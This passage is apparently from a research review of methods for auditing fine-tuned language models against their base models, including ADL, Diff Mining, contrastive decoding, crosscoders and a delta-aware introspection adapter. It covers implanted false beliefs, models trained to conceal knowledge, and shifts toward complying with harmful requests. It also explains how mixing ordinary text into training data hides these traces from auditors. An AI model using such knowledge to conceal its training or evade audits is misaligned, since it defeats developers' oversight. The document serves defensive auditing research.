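Most of the internal tools in these tests are applied only to the fine-tuned model. AuditBench's agent has no tool that subtracts the base model's activations or probabilities from the fine-tuned model's. Its sparse autoencoder comes from the original Llama and its activation oracle was trained on the base model's activations, but the agent uses both to interpret only the fine-tuned model. The steering vectors come from contrasting pairs of prompts in that same model.

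Sheshadri and colleagues compared three of their retrained models with the base model, using sampled answers and activations, but only to look for side effects of the retraining. They found some, such as a made-up parameter count for the fictional assistant.

As a control, Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditor the same readings from the base model, to check that the tools were not just picking up something Gemma or Llama already had. For the Taboo word, the auditor scored 19% with logit lens readings from the base model, 84% with those from the fine-tuned model, and 42% with no readings. The encoded instruction was a partial exception, because Llama could already decode some Base64 before fine-tuning.

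Karvonen and colleagues ran the only test here that gave an auditor the differences in activations. They fine-tuned six models on harmful advice in a narrow field, mixed half-and-half with ordinary chat, and fed these differences to their oracle in place of the usual ADL readings. The oracle and ADL both averaged 2 out of 5, a score that means the agent identified the field, such as risky financial advice. Both did slightly better than methods that used only outputs. The oracle needed no tuning for each model, whereas ADL needed about 100 trial runs to find its steering strength.

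AuditBench's finding that output methods beat internal ones therefore applies only to methods that read a single model, and does not cover ADL, crosscoders, Diff Mining or CDD, which also need the base model. Llama 3.3 70B and the 56 models are publicly available, so researchers could give the same agent these methods as tools.

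## Do these methods work on ordinary fine-tuning?

Researchers built nearly every model in these tests by training it on one subject or behavior, then checked whether a method could find what they had trained in. Ordinary fine-tuning is more varied. A company that adapts a chat model to customer support trains it on thousands of unrelated conversations. The model may then refuse fewer dangerous requests, a change that nobody intended and no auditor knows to look for.

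### Mixing in ordinary text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* directly tests the effect of dilution. The researchers mixed 40,000 synthetic documents for each false story with increasing amounts of web text, up to 80,000 passages (a ratio of 1:2), and trained Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on the mixtures. They then applied the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which averages the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations on unrelated text.

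Adding only 4,000 passages, a ratio of 1:0.1, weakened the trace considerably. In Qwen and Gemma, it kept shrinking as the researchers added more, although some tokens related to the story remained in Qwen at every ratio. In Llama, the trace fell to baseline at 1:0.1. Llama also accepted the false facts less, so the trace may have faded partly because the model had learned less. Qwen and Gemma lost much less of the belief than Llama did.

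At a 1:1 ratio, no agent given the ADL readings averaged above 2 out of 5, the score for naming only the subject. Slocum and colleagues use the same ratio to implant facts, and add a masked tag that should weaken the trace further. ADL would probably fail on a model trained this way, even though the model would still answer 450°F when asked about baking.

The trace shrinks by more than the dilution alone would predict. At 1:0.1, about 91% of the training texts still concern the false story, so a proportional effect would lose only 9% of its strength. Overfitting explains the result better. A few thousand web passages are enough to penalize a model that expects cakes everywhere, and the model can lower its loss by learning to tell the two kinds of text apart. When the researchers repeated their replacement test on the diluted models, the component along the trace helped less in predicting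 the synthetic documents.

Two other remedies were less useful. Training on fewer synthetic documents shrank the trace but also weakened the belief, and removing unwanted concepts during fine-tuning had limited effect.

*Diff Mining* counts the tokens whose logits rise most often. Kocher and colleagues compared it with ADL on versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the cake documents, at ratios from 1:0 to 1:2. At every ratio, a larger share of Diff Mining's tokens were relevant to baking, and an agent that saw those tokens scored higher.

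One likely reason is that Diff Mining counts a small rise in the logit for "cake" whenever it is among the 100 largest at a position, so small rises at many positions add up. ADL needs a shift big enough to stand out in an average. At a ratio of 1:0.5, Diff Mining worked well with a few hundred passages and about ten positions from each, but it got worse with much less text.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the weaker logit-lens version of ADL, and they tested only one model, Qwen3 1.7B. ADL's trace never quite disappeared in that model, so it may be the easiest of the three small models to audit after dilution, and Llama would be a harder test.

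Diluting the training data also led Diff Mining to promote tokens related to pornography in many of the mixed models. Kocher and colleagues suggest that either the web text contained such language, or earlier training had suppressed it and the web text brought it back. If the second explanation is right, Diff Mining found a real, unintended change. But an auditor who did not know about the web text could easily conclude that someone had trained the model on pornography.

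### Training on many subjects

Chat tuning turns a pretrained model into an assistant by training it on many kinds of task. The ADL study applied its lens to chat tuning and found minimal traces or none. Vision-language models that other researchers had adapted to a specific domain had partly readable traces, though weaker than those in narrowly fine-tuned models. The study concludes that the traces seem specific to narrow fine-tuning.

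This makes another of their results less impressive. ADL could still identify implanted facts when the only available reference was the model from before chat tuning. But if chat tuning adds little to the average difference, it would have done little to obscure the implanted subject.

Averaging over unrelated text is a poor way to study chat tuning, because much of what an assistant learns depends on the request, such as which questions to refuse and which to answer. Crosscoders are better suited to these changes. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* applied them to a chat-tuned model and, according to the ADL study, found various interesting signals. Success is harder to measure here than with implanted facts, because there is no complete list of what chat tuning changed to check the features against.

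Training examples that cover many subjects may still share a style. Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on a public version of Llama 70B trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1 model. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay". An auditor could correctly infer from these words that the model had learned to reason in writing, but they would not help the auditor find a false belief the model had also learned.

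They also tested public models trained to have a particular character. For a model trained to love mathematics, words for mathematics in several languages were among those that gained the most at up to 85% of positions. That model talks openly about this interest, so an auditor could learn as much by chatting with it.

### Recovering real datasets

Brzozowski and colleagues tried Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD), which amplifies the difference in next-token probabilities while the model writes, on models whose training data was not invented for an audit. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B separately on four published datasets: CLadder (formal questions about causes), COPA (everyday cause and effect), Corr2Cause (what follows from a correlation), and TRAM (reasoning about time). They also trained a fifth model on all four datasets. Each model had one version with written reasoning in the training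 answers and one without, for ten models in total.

The procedure was the same as for the false stories, except for the grading criteria. For a high score, the description had to identify the kind of reasoning, the task and the format of the questions and answers. The table gives the average of three grades.

| Training data | CDD, no written reasoning | CDD, written reasoning | ADL, no written reasoning | ADL, written reasoning |
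|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| COPA | 5 | 5 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Corr2Cause | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| TRAM | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.3 |
| All four | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

CDD reproduced invented entities from CLadder word for word. From the model trained on all four datasets with written reasoning, it recovered each dataset's question template. ADL picked up phrases about dates and times but little else. CDD's main weakness was missing the written reasoning in the CLadder, Corr2Cause and TRAM models.

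These results extend CDD beyond false stories, but the training was still narrow. Each dataset repeats its own templates, so a model can learn to produce them from an empty prompt, much as the cake models learned to write baking documents. Even the mixed model was trained on only four datasets. The datasets are also public, so the language model that wrote the descriptions may have recognized them.

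The three grades agree closely, which Brzozowski and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. But all three are grades of the same description from one run, so they do not show whether another run would have produced an equally good description.

### Side effects in public models

In all of these tests, the auditor was looking for what the training was meant to teach. A developer may worry more about changes the training was not meant to cause, such as a support model becoming more willing to help with fraud. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studied such changes in models that other people had made.

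They downloaded 213 add-ons for Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They ran each fine-tuned model and its base model on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks, hate and privacy violations. A language model scored every reply from 1 (refuses) to 5 (fully complies). For category c, the shift was

Δe = (fine-tuned model's average score) − (base model's average score).

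The researchers labelled a shift between −0.08 and 0.08 "largely unchanged", a larger shift "slightly" safer or riskier, and a shift of 0.60 or more in either direction "substantially" safer or riskier. They then trained an introspection adapter, an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed, to report these labels.

An ordinary introspection adapter does not read what the fine-tuning adds to a layer's output. Yoshida and colleagues built one that does, the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA). In a layer with input x and base weights W₀, let d be the fine-tuning's addition. With DAIA attached, the layer's output is

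h = W₀x + B[A₁N₁(W₀x) ; A₂N₂(d)].

Here A₁, A₂ and B are learned matrices, the semicolon joins two vectors end to end, and N₁ and N₂ are layer normalizations, which bring vectors to a standard scale. The adapter takes the base model's output and the fine-tuning's contribution as separate inputs. Both are already available while the model runs, unless someone has merged the fine-tuning into the base weights.

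In this design, d now reaches the layer's output only through the adapter's learned matrices, so the system that writes the report is no longer the fine-tuned model that users would interact with. "Self-report" describes this process only loosely, and "trained decoder" may be a better term. Normalization also removes most of the information about d's size, even though the adapter has to distinguish slight from substantial changes. Still, removing the normalization made the results worse.

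Yoshida and colleagues kept add-ons from the same Hugging Face account together when they split the models into training and test sets, so that near-copies could not appear in both. The hardest test used models and categories that were not in the training set; the categories were financial harm, sexual content, copyright and elections. The table shows results for predicting only whether a model became safer, became riskier or stayed the same. Macro-F1 averages performance over the three answers, so a method that ignores the rarer ones scores badly.

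| Method | Qwen accuracy | Qwen macro-F1 | Gemma accuracy | Gemma macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest answer | 48.4 | 21.7 | 51.0 | 22.5 |
| Probe on the activations | 45.0 | 39.4 | 47.1 | 33.1 |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 47.0 | 33.8 | 43.6 | 36.7 |
| DAIA | 56.3 | 43.5 | 51.9 | 26.3 |

DAIA was best on both measures for Qwen. For Gemma, its accuracy was less than a point above what you would get by always giving the most common answer, and its macro-F1 was lower than the ordinary adapter's and the probe's. Averaged over all the classification measures, it was about level with the ordinary adapter on unseen models with familiar categories (52.1 versus 51.9). On familiar models with unseen categories, it scored lower than the probe (52.3 versus 54.1). Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that classification alone does not show that DAIA has a clear practical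 advantage over a probe.

The test set is also small. Training used 172 of the 213 models and some others were set aside for validation, which leaves about 20 for the final tests. With four unseen categories, that makes roughly 80 model-category pairs across the two base models, so DAIA's eight-point lead on Qwen over always guessing the most common answer may come from only a few pairs. Some labels are also sensitive to small scoring changes. The elections category has 20 prompts, so a two-point change in the score of one reply moves the average by 0.1, enough to change the label from "largely unchanged" to "slightly riskier".

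Yoshida and colleagues also varied DAIA's inputs, and their results suggest that a difference in activations is not enough by itself. In the hardest test on Qwen, with all five labels, the full adapter had a macro-F1 of 32.5. It scored 18.4 when both inputs were the base output, 17.4 when both were the fine-tuning's contribution, and 17.5 when it received the sum of the two. The same change may mean different things in different contexts, which would explain why the adapter needs both inputs.

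They also took pairs of fine-tuned models that had shifted in opposite directions and copied activations from one to the other just before it wrote "safer" or "riskier". Copying the fine-tuning's contribution shifted the answer towards the other model's more with DAIA than with the ordinary adapter. But copying the base weights' output in late layers had a larger effect in both, so most of the judgment happens outside the adapter.

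Adapters can write reports, which probes cannot do. Yoshida and colleagues had a language model compare the base and fine-tuned models' replies and write ten reference reports for each model and category. Adapter reports scored far higher than reports from fine-tuned models without an adapter, and DAIA scored higher than the ordinary adapter in every setting. But the models without an adapter had no training in writing such reports. A fairer baseline would be a report about a different fine-tuned model, because general statements such as "I still refuse most direct requests" may be true of many fine-tuned models.

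All of DAIA's training labels come from comparing sampled answers, so it cannot reveal any change the benchmark would miss. Its advantage is that it requires less testing, since a developer with hundreds of fine-tuned models could ask each one a few questions and run the full benchmark only on those whose answers indicate a problem. It would not help find a false belief about cakes, because none of its training labels concerns what a model believes.

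### Developers' own comparisons

Developers can compare models more easily than outside auditors can. They have the checkpoints and know the training data, and they often build a new release by refining an earlier one, which gives them an obvious model to compare it with.

Anthropic used at least one of these methods, logit diff amplification, on a model it released. According to Kocher and colleagues, Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a section of about four pages on the method, which Goodfire used to bring out rare behaviors.

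Amplification is harder to interpret on a commercial model than on a model trained to give bad medical advice. Developers deliberately change many things between releases, including tone, formatting and when to refuse, and amplification exaggerates all of these changes along with any unintended ones.

### How much a null result is worth

Suppose an auditor applies one of these methods and finds nothing. If p is the probability the auditor gave to a hidden subject beforehand, s the method's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate, the probability afterward is

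p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The table starts from p = 0.5 and assumes no false alarms. A higher false-alarm rate would make a null result less reassuring.

| Method | Published detection rate | Probability left after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| ADL with five queries, naming the subject of a narrow fine-tune | 91% | 8% |
| CDD, recovering specific details of an implanted story | 80% (16 of 20 models) | 17% |
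| Diff Mining, finding a given one of 52 concealed beliefs | About a third | About 40% |

These detection rates apply only to models like those in the tests. ADL's 91% comes from narrowly trained models. Its detection rate is much lower when the training data is diluted 1:1 with other data. If it were 20%, finding nothing would only reduce the probability that the model has hidden knowledge from 50% to 44%. After chat tuning, an auditor should expect ADL to find nothing, whatever the model has learned. CDD's rate also comes from narrow training, and its causal-reasoning tests do not show how far the rate would fall with dilution. Diff Mining's rate is more relevant to an audit because it comes from a model trained to conceal its beliefs, but it is also the lowest of the three.

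Kassem and colleagues used crosscoders designed for narrow fine-tuning and found a relevant feature in all ten models they tested. Because all ten were narrowly fine-tuned, this is weak evidence that the method would work on a broadly fine-tuned model. A crosscoder may also miss a change that appears only on inputs missing from the text the crosscoder was trained on.

Introspection adapters tend to report some behavior even when there is none, so they seldom give a null result. DAIA can answer "largely unchanged", which appears to be the most common correct answer in its data. On Gemma, with unseen models and categories, it did little better than always giving the most common answer, so "largely unchanged" should hardly reassure an auditor.

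An auditor with the base model's weights can estimate s instead of taking it from a paper. They could implant a harmless false fact in a copy of the base model by training it on generated documents, mixed with the kind of data the developer probably used, and check whether the method finds the fact. Generating the documents is cheap, though training a large model on them costs more. The proportion of ordinary data matters most, since a ratio of 1:0.1 was enough to hide the trace in one of the three small models.
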